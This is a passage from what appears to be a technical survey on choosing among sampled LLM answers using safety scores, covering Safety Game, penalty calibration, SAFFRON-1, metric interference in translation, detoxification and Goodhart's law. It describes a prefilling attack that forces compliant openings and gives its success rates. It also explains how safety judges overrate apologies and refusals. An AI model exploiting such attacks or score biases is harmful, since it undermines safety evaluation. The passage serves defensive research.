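The scores in Safety Game are logarithms of probabilities, so an extremely low risk score can offset a very high one when they are averaged, and the budget allows more risk than it appears to. Suppose a classifier gives the refusal a 10% chance of being unsafe, one candidate 0.01% and a more helpful candidate 90%. The two candidates' margins relative to the refusal are about −6.9 and +2.2. An equal mixture has an average margin of −2.4, which looks much safer than the refusal, but by the classifier's own estimates it returns an unsafe answer 45% of the time.

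### Safety Game on SORRY-Bench

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested Safety Game on SORRY-Bench, where people had labelled a stored answer unsafe if it gave real help with the harmful request. They used five language models as scorers and compared Safety Game with six baselines. The baselines rank answers by the probability the model assigns to the text, by the model's judgement of whether the answer is correct, or by combinations of the two.

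They report an expected fulfilment rate, which is the probability a method assigns to answers labelled unsafe, averaged over the 440 requests. A lower rate is safer.

| Scoring model | Safety Game | Best of the six baselines |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.051 | 0.272 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.142 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.167 | 0.304 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.223 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.415 | 0.220 |

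Picking a stored answer at random would give a rate of about 0.30. With the first three models in the table, the baselines did little better. This is expected, because none of the six baselines is designed to measure safety. Beating them shows that self-probing carried useful information about safety, but doesn't show much about whether the linear program is a good way to use that information.

The smallest model did worse than a random pick. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to its poorly calibrated scores, which fits, because the rule relies on calibrated scores. The program selects the most helpful mixture of answers within a risk limit, and on a harmful request the answer that scores as most helpful is often the one that complies. If the risk score doesn't rate such answers as risky, the program will favour them.

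### Different rules on identical scores

A second test on the same requests separates the effect of the selection rule from that of the score. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh gave every rule the same risk scores, taken from Llama Guard, and the same helpfulness scores. They also used another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate how useful the safe answers were. On its scale, 1 is a flat refusal, 2 is a refusal with a standard explanation, and 3 is a refusal that offers relevant information or a safe alternative.

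| Rule | Expected fulfilment rate | Safe picks out of 440 | Refusal quality (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest answer only | 0.157 | 436 | 1.99 |
| Filter at 0.5 unsafe, then most helpful | 0.180 | 284 | 2.02 |
| Filter at 0.1 unsafe, then most helpful | 0.109 | 392 | not reported |
| Linear program, T = −2 | 0.155 | 419 | 2.11 |
| Linear program, T = −5 | 0.011 | 436 | 2.01 |
| Linear program, T = 0 | 0.397 | 262 | 1.95 |

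In the first two columns of numbers, the fulfilment rate covers the whole distribution from which a method draws, while the count of safe picks covers one chosen answer per request. For the linear program with T = −2, drawing from the mixture would give a safe answer on about 372 requests, whereas the single picks were safe on 419. A developer using this method should therefore return the most probable answer rather than draw one at random.

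The gap is harder to explain for the safest-answer rule. If this rule returns one answer per request and only four of the 440 are unsafe, its fulfilment rate should be 0.009. The reported rate of 0.157 must come from a version that spreads its choice over several answers. For a system that shows each user one answer, the count of safe picks is more relevant, and the simplest rule made 17 more safe picks than the linear program.

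*Safety Game* gives two figures for the number of safe picks made by the strictest filter, 392 in a table, as above, and 338 in the text. Its claim that the linear program recovered 81 more is based on the lower figure. With the higher figure, the program is still ahead by 27 requests. But the same filter has a lower fulfilment rate than the program with T = −2, so the program's advantage over filtering depends on which measure the developer trusts.

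The theory assumes that the budget T is zero or more, so that the refusal always meets it, but the main comparison used T = −2, which the refusal does not meet. With T = 0, the tightest budget the theory allows, the method had a fulfilment rate of 0.397, worse than picking at random. With T = −5, it matched the safest-answer rule on safe picks and had almost the same refusal quality. The linear program lets the developer trade safety against informativeness by adjusting T, but the right value has to be found by testing on labelled examples.

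Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also added random noise to the Llama Guard scores. The number of safe picks stayed at about 419 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, then fell to 381 at 2.0 and 336 at 5.0. The decline is gentle, but random noise is an easy test, because averaging over candidates doesn't cancel a systematic error such as scoring every answer with an apology too high.

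### Refusals as a cheap way to score well

A refusal easily gets a high safety score. It requires no knowledge of the subject and contains little that a safety judge could penalise. Many judges also give a higher score for the apology itself, as the previous section described. A developer who selects only by safety should therefore expect more refusals as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

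The evidence is mixed on whether this pull produces empty answers. With Llama Guard as the scorer, the safest answers had an average quality of 1.99, so they were typically refusals with some explanation. The linear program raised average quality by only 0.12 and produced 17 more unsafe answers, which is a poor trade when all the requests are harmful.

The self-probing test suggests the opposite, though only indirectly, because its baseline ranked answers by the model's own probability and not by safety. With GPT-OSS-20B, this baseline picked a safe answer on 436 requests, with an average quality of 0.95. Safety Game picked a safe answer on only 345, but with an average quality of 1.64. The 0.95 average is below the scale's minimum of 1, so there was an error in the scoring or the reporting.

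SORRY-Bench can't measure the main harm of refusals, which is turning down reasonable requests, because refusing is acceptable on every request in it. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh ran a small test for this harm on 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. Half were ordinary, and half were medical, financial, legal or computer security questions that might lead a cautious system to refuse. Safety Game fell back on the refusal for three of the 100.

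On the ordinary prompts, a judge preferred Safety Game's answers to reference answers 93% of the time, compared with 97% when the developer picked the most helpful candidate. The difference is two answers out of 50. The test did not include the safest-answer rule, which is the most likely to refuse too often, so how much that rule increases refusals of ordinary requests is still unmeasured.

### Calibrating the penalty

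The weighted sum is easier to use if λ can be set from data. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate the λ that meets a safety budget chosen by the developer. Their score for an answer is r − λc, where r comes from a reward model for helpfulness and c from a cost model trained to predict harmfulness. A lower cost means a safer answer, and costs can be negative.

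To find λ, Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them all. For any value of λ, a formula estimates the average cost of the selected answers, using a smoothed version of selection that gives more weight to answers with higher penalised scores. Raising λ never increases this average, so a program can repeatedly test the middle of the range and discard the half that can't contain the solution, until the average meets the budget. To be cautious, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and used a value near the top of the resulting λ values.

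Their results for best-of-20 on a three-billion-parameter Llama show how sharply the required λ can rise as the budget tightens. Without a penalty, the average cost was −3.50. A budget of −4.00 required a λ of about 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.50 required 17.4. No λ could reach −5.00, because the model's own answers were not safe enough. This is useful to know before deployment, because a developer picking λ by hand might keep raising it without realising that the pool contained no safer answers.

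The method controls only the average over all prompts, so a system can meet the budget by being very safe on most requests and quite dangerous on a few. The calibration also assumes that later users will ask similar questions, and that the developer will sample at least as many candidates as in the calibration, because the same λ is too strict with fewer.

Chittepu and colleagues used separate reward and cost models to evaluate the selected answers on 1,024 test prompts. By these models' scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under a similar constraint, did better.

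GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave about the same average ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, because its two ratings tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the reward and cost models). That is plausible, but the penalty may also have mostly improved what the cost models measure. The experiment had no human ratings to test either explanation.

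#### Penalising only the excess

An ordinary penalty charges for every bit of risk, so a large λ pushes the choice towards refusals even when a useful answer is safe enough. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, charge only for cost above a threshold d:

score = r − λ × max(0, c − d)

In the drain example with λ = 20, the ordinary penalty returns refusal A. If the developer allows a risk of 0.10 and penalises only risk above that level, B keeps its full helpfulness score of 0.5, C falls to −0.2 and D to −11, so the rule returns B. This rule works much like a filter, except that it still returns a candidate when all of them exceed the threshold, while a filter would return nothing.

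Pandit and colleagues used this score for best-of-10 on 80 prompts and had a human expert review the selected answers. Their system gave a safe answer on 76 prompts, and on 73 the answer was both safe and helpful. With Safe RLHF, best-of-10 gave a safe answer on 49 prompts and a safe and helpful one on 44. We can't tell from this comparison how much the selection rule contributed, because the two systems also used different trained language models and cost models.

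Another of their experiments suggests that selection contributed little to the gap between the systems. With only one answer generated per prompt, people rated 93.6% of their trained model's answers safe, compared with 64.0% for Safe RLHF. The best-of-10 results work out at 95% and 61%, though the two experiments used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Steering the answer during generation

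All the rules so far choose among complete candidates. If safe answers are rare, most of the computation goes into finishing answers that were already going wrong. An alternative is to score partial answers and continue only the promising ones. Beam search, for example, keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each in several ways, scores the extensions and keeps the best.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, tested this against an attack that forces the model's answer to begin with words of compliance, such as the first step of a set of instructions. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and scored its outputs for safety with a small version of Llama Guard. They gave each method as much computation as best-of-32. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Harmful HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts.

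| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.758 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.409 |

Plain best-of-N beat both standard search methods. The search methods call the scoring model for every extension they consider, so they use much of their compute on scoring. SAFFRON-1 is a beam search with a different kind of scoring model, which predicts the safety scores of all possible next tokens in a single call. Qiu and colleagues trained this model on four million of Llama Guard's scores for partial texts. They also banned tokens that never appeared in the training texts, because the predicted scores for such tokens would be arbitrary and the search might select them.

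Best-of-32 also shows the limits of sampling. If every prompt had the same 10.3% chance of yielding a safe answer, 32 draws would include at least one about 97% of the time, and a score that reliably picked it out would cut the attack's success rate to about 3%. The actual rate was 58%. Either many prompts almost never produced a safe answer once the attack had set the opening words, or the score did not rank the safe answers highest.

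Widening SAFFRON-1's search from one partial answer to 16 lowered the attack success rate from 0.827 to 0.497, and widening it to 64 lowered the rate to 0.336. But the experiments stopped each answer after 32 tokens, roughly two sentences, and an answer that looks harmless at that point can still become dangerous later.

#### A budget for each answer

InferenceGuard, the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), starts each answer with a safety budget d and subtracts a safety cost at every step. Costs can't be negative, so budget that has been used can't be regained. If d is 1 and the first three steps cost 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the budget runs out at the third step, and a very large penalty steers the search towards another continuation. The full method can also give later costs less weight. When only complete answers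 can be scored, a small trained network uses the model's internal state to estimate how a partial answer will turn out.

This limit is stricter than the others because it applies to each answer. Safety Game limits the average over a mixture of answers to one prompt, and a calibrated penalty limits the average over many prompts. InferenceGuard has a theorem that its answers stay within budget "almost surely", meaning with a probability approaching one. The theorem applies to an ideal solution to the search problem, and it defines safety as whatever the cost function measures. In practice, Ji and colleagues report that 91.04% of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training.

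### More samples without a safety criterion

Drawing more samples does not by itself make the final answer safer. Systems often combine samples by majority vote, returning the most common answer. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using eight models and 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options would be unsafe and which would carry a high risk of harm to a patient. Most of the models answered each question 20 times, and two large ones answered three or five times.

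| Information given to the model | Unsafe answers, single → vote | High-risk errors, single → vote |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.1% → 1.1% | 9.4% → 9.1% |
| Evidence written by clinicians, plus a distracting sentence | 0.3% → 0.2% | 2.8% → 2.8% |
| Text retrieved from a radiology website | 1.1% → 1.1% | 7.4% → 6.9% |

Unsafe answers were rare even without voting, at about two questions in 200, so a vote could do little to reduce them. High-risk errors were more common, but voting hardly changed their rate. The models' samples mostly agreed with one another, even when they were wrong, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share or give extra weight to a safe minority answer. Better information made far more difference than voting. Across all 34 models in the study, evidence written by clinicians who knew the correct answer cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%.

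## Does it help to select by the same metric that judges the result?

Selecting outputs by the metric that will judge them improves the result on that metric. If a developer plans to report Llama Guard scores, no other selection score can produce better ones from the same candidates than Llama Guard itself. The size of this advantage depends on how closely the other score agrees with Llama Guard. But selecting this way makes the reported score weaker evidence of true safety.

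### How much a matching score gains

Suppose that, among the candidates for one prompt, the selection criterion and the evaluation metric are jointly normal. Each score then follows a bell curve, and the relationship between them is a straight line plus random scatter. Let Z be a candidate's score on the criterion, in standard deviations above the prompt's average. The evaluation metric M then has the form

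M = μ + ρσZ + R

where μ and σ are the metric's mean and standard deviation, ρ is its correlation with the criterion, and R is a random remainder that averages zero and doesn't depend on Z.

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the largest Z. It ignores R, so R still averages zero among the winners. Compared with a single random answer, the metric therefore rises on average by

gain = ρ × σ × m_N

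where m_N is the expected largest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of the metric.

| N | Matching criterion (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

If the selection criterion has a correlation of 0.6 with the metric, picking the best of 16 candidates raises the metric by 1.06 standard deviations. Selecting by the metric itself raises it by about as much, 1.03, with only four candidates, and by 1.77 with 16. Because m_N grows slowly with N, the criterion with a correlation of 0.6 would need about 370 candidates to reach 1.77.

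As in Kadadekar's audit, the relevant correlation is among answers to the same prompt, not across a whole dataset. The formula also assumes that the correlation is the same at every score, which is wrong if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

The same formula gives the gain in true safety when ρ is the selection score's correlation with true safety. Suppose Llama Guard and a second score each have a correlation of 0.5 with true safety and 0.6 with each other. Best-of-16 then raises true safety by 0.88 standard deviations whichever score is used to select. But the Llama Guard score rises by 1.77 standard deviations when selecting by Llama Guard, and by only 1.06 when selecting by the other score. If Llama Guard is the evaluation metric, selecting by it as well improves the reported result by 0.71 standard deviations without making the answers any safer. Using the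 evaluation metric for selection makes the answers safer only if it measures true safety better than the other score does.

### Practical reasons to use one score

Using one score for both selection and evaluation also means using one definition of safety. If a developer selects with a lenient judge and evaluates with a much stricter one, such as Claude Haiku on regulated subjects, many of the failures will reflect differences between the judges' policies. Generating more candidates won't fix those failures, because the selection score doesn't favour answers that the stricter judge would accept.

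Using the same metric for selection and evaluation also lets a developer use the same threshold for both. Suppose a company will release a system only if its answers stay below a risk of 0.1 according to Llama Guard. If a filter uses the same classifier and limit, every answer it accepts will pass. With a different score, the developer has to find an equivalent limit from data, and the right limit may differ between types of question, such as medical and legal ones.

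### Tuning for the metric in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have worked with this trade-off for more than twenty years. Their most familiar metric, BLEU, measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same sentence (the reference). Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the field's standard method for tuning a system to such a metric.

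The translation systems of the time ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as how natural the wording was. Minimum error rate training searches for the weights whose top-ranked translations get the best metric score. Ordinary gradient methods don't work because the metric changes only when a new candidate reaches the top. But as the weights move in one direction, each candidate's weighted sum changes along a straight line, so a program can calculate exactly where the top candidate changes and compare the metric's value in the intervals between those points. Unlike best-of-N, the method uses the metric only during tuning, on sentences that already have reference translations.

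In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned a Chinese-to-English system separately for many metrics and scored each version on all of them. The table shows three of these metrics. METEOR resembles BLEU but also gives credit for synonyms. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better.

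| Tuned for | BLEU | METEOR | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 43.29 | 76.75 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 44.68 | 84.74 |
| TER | 28.81 | 38.65 | 71.33 |

Of these three versions, the best on each metric is the one tuned for it. The tuning metric didn't have to match the evaluation metric exactly, though, and an exact match often didn't give the best score. The BLEU score in the table counts sequences of up to four words, and a version tuned for sequences of up to three reached 32.52 on it. This can happen because tuning and evaluation use different sets of sentences. In best-of-N, the criterion chooses among the same outputs that the evaluation scores, so the matching criterion always gives the best score.

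Cer and colleagues also asked people to compare the translations of 200 sentences, to test an assumption they quote from Och, that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". Earlier studies had found that TER and its refinement TERp matched human judgement better than BLEU. Yet people preferred the BLEU-tuned Chinese system to the TERp-tuned one on 57.5% of sentences, and for Arabic there was no real difference. A metric that matches human judgement well on ordinary outputs may therefore still be a poor one to optimise.

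### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Later translation systems use the metric while translating, much as best-of-N does. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system samples many translations of a sentence. A new sentence has no human reference, so the system scores each candidate against all the others as if they were references, and returns the one with the highest average score. A related method, quality estimation decoding, is best-of-N with a metric that needs no reference.

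Many of the metrics in this work are neural, meaning that a trained model predicts how people would rate a translation. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared neural metrics with older ones that count matching words or characters. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and selected with one metric at a time. On average, every metric gave its best score to the translations it had selected. The average score on BLEURT, a neural metric, was 77.3 for greedy decoding, in which the system always takes the most probable next token. It was 82.3 when BLEURT selected the translations, and at most 78.1 when any other single metric did.

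Selecting translations by one metric also raised scores on similar metrics. Translations selected with CometKiwi23-XXL scored 86.6 on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, compared with 82.3 for greedy decoding. Their BLEU score was 19.9, lower than the 26.4 for greedy decoding.

### Metric interference

Once a metric has chosen the outputs, its score for them is no longer independent evidence that they are good. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference, which they define as using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Related metrics also cause the problem because they tend to make the same mistakes, since developers often train them on similar data with similar architectures.

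Language models that act as judges have this problem too. In one test, Pombal and colleagues selected among 20 Chinese-to-English translations of each sentence using either a language model built to grade text (Prometheus 2 or InstructScore) or COMET, a neural translation metric. The table also includes chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters. Higher scores are better for all four metrics.

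| Selection criterion | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

Selecting with either judge raised the scores from both judges and lowered the scores on both translation metrics, COMET and chrF. A developer who selected with Prometheus 2 and used InstructScore as an independent check would therefore have found a small improvement. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so the experiment can't show whether they got better or worse.

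Pombal and colleagues compared COMET-selected English-to-Chinese translations with the same system's greedy translations. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of the change for about 63% of sentences. Most of the disagreement came from the roughly one-third of sentences where the COMET score rose while the chrF score fell. A developer who reads a few selected outputs may therefore see mostly cases where the metrics agree, even if the average is misleading.

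In a 2024 translation competition, a system that had used COMET to select its outputs came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but human raters did not place it first in all of them.

Switching to another single metric would not have helped much. For comparisons involving this system, Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's ranking, and the confidence in that ranking, matched the human evaluation. COMET scored 0.828 out of 1, and three other neural metrics scored between 0.820 and 0.822.

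Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated score. They trained a model on translations that COMET had not selected, to predict COMET's score from the scores of several other metrics. For the COMET-selected system, they used the predicted score in place of the real one. In the main test, overall agreement with people stayed at 0.828, while agreement on comparisons with the strongest rival systems rose from 0.678 to 0.685. The improvement is small, probably because the metrics used for the prediction share some of COMET's errors.

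### When metrics disagree

If the selected metric rises and another falls, the outputs have not necessarily got worse. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) report a typical case in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 256 English-to-German candidates from a small translation model and selected by BLEURT, using a faster version of minimum Bayes risk decoding that estimates some of the comparisons. Compared with the system's translations without this selection, BLEURT rose by 6.863 points and BLEU fell by 1.401. The standard method gave similar results, with a rise of 7.361 and a fall of 1.380.

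The fall in BLEU doesn't by itself prove that the translations were worse, because BLEU penalises correct translations that use different words. If the reference is "The shop closes at six in the evening", the translation "The store shuts at 6 p.m." shares only the words "the" and "at", and no two-word sequence. Selection by BLEURT can favour such translations because BLEURT is designed to score meaning. In the same experiment, COMET rose by 2.002 points and two other neural metrics rose by about one point each. Soetedjo and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results show that the metrics disagree but not which is right.

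In an earlier study, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) selected translations by BLEURT. Human raters scored these translations significantly higher than those from beam search, the usual method at the time. BLEU tended to score them lower, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected a real improvement.

Kovacs and colleagues found that, with a stronger translation system, selecting by a single neural metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. Professional-style error annotation gave each translation a penalty between 0 and 25, covering up to 400 passages in each of six language pairs.

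The same rater marked the errors in every version of a passage, so a strict rater affected all methods equally. The selected translations were significantly worse than the greedy ones in four combinations of metric and language pair.

Raters judged the translations selected by the metric MetricX-QE to be worse than greedy translations, but six other neural metrics scored them higher. Two neural metrics, COMET22 and BLEURT, scored them lower, as did the metrics that count matching words or characters. The fall in BLEU agreed with the raters in this case, so a developer can't simply ignore it either.

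MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation that reads well but is wrong, much like the painkiller answer that was selected for its safety score. In the Chinese original, an online seller says that an order hasn't been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. In the translation, the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, so there was less to gain, and the selected translations were often less accurate. If this is right, a selection score that improves a weak model's outputs may not help a strong model, so a developer should repeat the human evaluation when the reference model changes.

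Selecting by several metrics together worked better. In the most successful version, a program ranked the 128 candidates on each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Raters found these translations significantly better than greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues reason that one metric's bias may give a bad translation a high score, but several metrics with different biases are less likely to all score it highly. But only one person rated each translation, so the study can't show how consistent the ratings were.

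### An early case from safety

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap between automatic and human judgement when they tried to stop a language model from producing insults, threats and hate speech. The usual evaluation used Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, to score 25 continuations of each prompt. The main result was the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for toxicity.

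One of their methods removed toxic documents from the training data, using Perspective API to find them because it was the closest match to the evaluation. Another method selected among the model's outputs with a different classifier, to keep selection and evaluation separate. This method generated up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none was that low.

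| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Selection among up to four outputs | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.01 |

People also found the outputs less toxic on average, so the methods did work. But the automatic score became much less reliable for the outputs it still rated as highly toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that, among continuations scoring above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the score implied. The gap grew as the methods became stronger, and with the strongest ones, most of the outputs that the classifier rated as likely to be toxic were false alarms.

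For example, suppose the classifier flags 100 outputs, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. A detoxification method removes 90% of the toxic ones but only half of the harmless ones. That leaves eight toxic outputs and ten harmless ones, so false alarms have risen from 20% to 56% of the flagged outputs, although the classifier hasn't changed.

Many of the false alarms mentioned identity groups. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score might therefore have removed mostly harmless text about gay people. Here the score overstated the remaining danger, whereas with best-of-N it usually overstates how safe the selected output is.

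Human ratings also differed from Perspective API scores in the comparison between dialects. According to the API, the filtered model was more likely to produce toxic text after tweets in African-American English (0.22) than after tweets in White-aligned English (0.14). Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

#### What detoxification cost

The strictest training filter removed 78% of the documents, and the resulting model was about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering worsened predictions more for text about female actors than about male actors, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans. It also worsened them more for tweets in African-American English, which the original model already predicted less well.

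Selection raised the model's loss, its average prediction error per token, by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group. This small rise is weak evidence that selection did little damage of this kind, because Welbl and colleagues prove that selection can't raise loss much even if the classifier is badly biased. For example, if selection makes a 20-token text about a female actor four times rarer, the text's loss per token rises by only ln 4 / 20, or about 0.07. Counting how often a subject appears before and after selection is a better way for a developer to check whether a safety score suppresses it.

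### Checks after selection

A careful study includes a held-out evaluator that played no part in selecting the outputs. The study of safety hacking in constrained best-of-N, for instance, uses separate evaluators. But an evaluator with a different name or developer isn't necessarily independent of the one used for selection. Welbl and colleagues' selection classifier and Perspective API were both trained on online comments, and language model judges from different developers can share a bias towards apologies.

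The normal model shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose true safety varies among candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and the selection score equals true safety plus an error with a standard deviation of 1.73, so the score's correlation with true safety is 0.5. A second judge makes errors of the same size. The table shows the average gains from best-of-16 in the same units.

| What the developer measures | Gain |
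|---|---|
| True safety | 0.88 |
| Selection score | 3.53 |
| Second judge, errors independent of the selection score's | 0.88 |
| Second judge, errors correlated at 0.6 | 2.47 |

If the second judge's errors are independent of the selection score's errors, it estimates the gain correctly on average, even though it is no more accurate than the score on any single output. If the errors are correlated, it overstates the gain almost threefold. A developer can check for shared errors using a set of human-labelled answers. If the score and the second judge are each wrong on 20% of answers, independent errors would coincide on about 4%. If both are wrong on the same 15%, the second judge adds little as a check.

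Human labels on the selected outputs are the most direct test of their safety. Labels on random candidates are less informative, because selection changes which errors reach the user. The sample should include outputs with excellent safety scores, since unsafe answers that were wrongly scored as safe will be among them. It also has to be large enough, because even if people find no unsafe answers among 300 selected outputs, the true rate could still be about 1%.

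Human raters also disagree with each other. In Welbl and colleagues' study, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.49 out of 1. At least three people rated each output, which reduces the effect of one person's mistake but not of a bias they all share.

The developer can compare results at several values of N to check whether harder selection is still worthwhile. Sampling 64 candidates per prompt once is enough, because the same candidates can be reused to estimate results for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Under the normal model, every gain should be 72% larger at N = 16 than at N = 4, because m_N rises from 1.03 to 1.77. If the selection score's gain grows by that much but the gain in human-rated safety grows by only 20%, the relationship between the two is weakening as N rises.

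## Why does selecting hard on a score change what the score measures?

An answer's safety score doesn't depend on how many candidates the developer samples (N), but a larger N changes the kind of answer that is selected. The highest-scoring of two candidates is usually an ordinary answer, while the highest-scoring of 500 typically comes from the top 0.2%, by score, of everything the reference model might write. A score can be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on these rare ones, and the result depends more on the rare ones as N grows.

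*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with the goal.

| Form | What goes wrong | Can it happen when a developer only samples from a fixed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | Yes, with any imperfect score |
| Extremal | The score and the goal are related differently at extreme scores | Yes, if N is large enough to reach those scores |
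| Causal | Someone changes the score, or something linked to it, without improving the goal | No, it needs an intervention |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the score | No, it needs an agent that adapts |

### Random error shrinks the gain

Suppose each candidate's true safety is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its score is that true safety plus an independent error, also standard normal. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Because safety and error vary equally, the selected candidate's true safety averages 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error.

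A developer who took the score at face value would think the gain in safety was twice as large as it is. Regressional error of this kind exaggerates the average improvement but doesn't reverse it, and the winner's average true safety keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. With 1,000 candidates, the winning score averages 4.58 and the winner's true safety averages 2.29. On an individual prompt, however, a winner that scores exactly 2.50 has about a 4% chance of being less safe than the average candidate.

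*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this form as the easiest to overcome, using Bayes' rule. In the example, that amounts to halving every score, which corrects the developer's estimate, but the same candidate still has the highest score.

The correction changes the winner only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the error has a variance of 1 on plain answers and 3 on answers written as stories. The best estimate of true safety is then half the score for a plain answer and a quarter of the score for a story. Best-of-N would choose a story that scores 3.2 over a plain answer that scores 2.4, even though the story's expected true safety is 0.8 and the plain answer's is 1.2.

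### Errors at the top can reverse it

Extremal failures are harder to foresee because they don't show up in ordinary answers. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference to that between interpolating within known data and extrapolating beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways an extremal failure can happen. The score may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases well and unusual ones badly, like the preference for apologies that many safety judges have. Or the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.

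Suppose a share e of a model's answers is unsafe yet outscores every safe answer. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − e)^N

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are safe, 29% are unsafe and score below the safe ones, and 1% are unsafe and score above all the others. Best-of-N returns a safe answer if the N sampled answers include at least one of the 70% and none of the 1%, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.29^N.

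| N | Chance that a falsely top-scoring answer is in the pool | Chance that the returned answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 70% |
| 4 | 4% | 95% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 36 | 30% | 70% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Selection works very well at first, because four candidates are enough to avoid most of the low-scoring unsafe answers. After that, each extra candidate mainly adds another chance of drawing one of the 1%. By N = 36, the selected answer is no safer than if the developer had generated only one.

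Ordinary tests could easily miss the problem. The score's AUC is 0.97, and a developer who labelled 100 random answers by hand would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the bad 1%.

### Interventions and adversaries

Causal failures come from changing how answers are produced rather than choosing among existing ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are safe, and that 80% of the safe ones contain an apology, compared with 10% of the unsafe ones. Among the answers with an apology, 89% are safe, so selecting for apologies helps. If the developer instead adds "always begin with an apology" to the prompt, every answer contains one. Unless the instruction also changes what the model explains, half of the answers are still unsafe, and the apology no longer helps distinguish them from the safe ones.

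*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates causal failure with the length of answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. This example fits training or prompting better than sampling. Making the model pad its answers lengthens them without improving them, but when a developer only picks among existing candidates, the longer ones are still more informative on average, so selecting them still improves quality somewhat.

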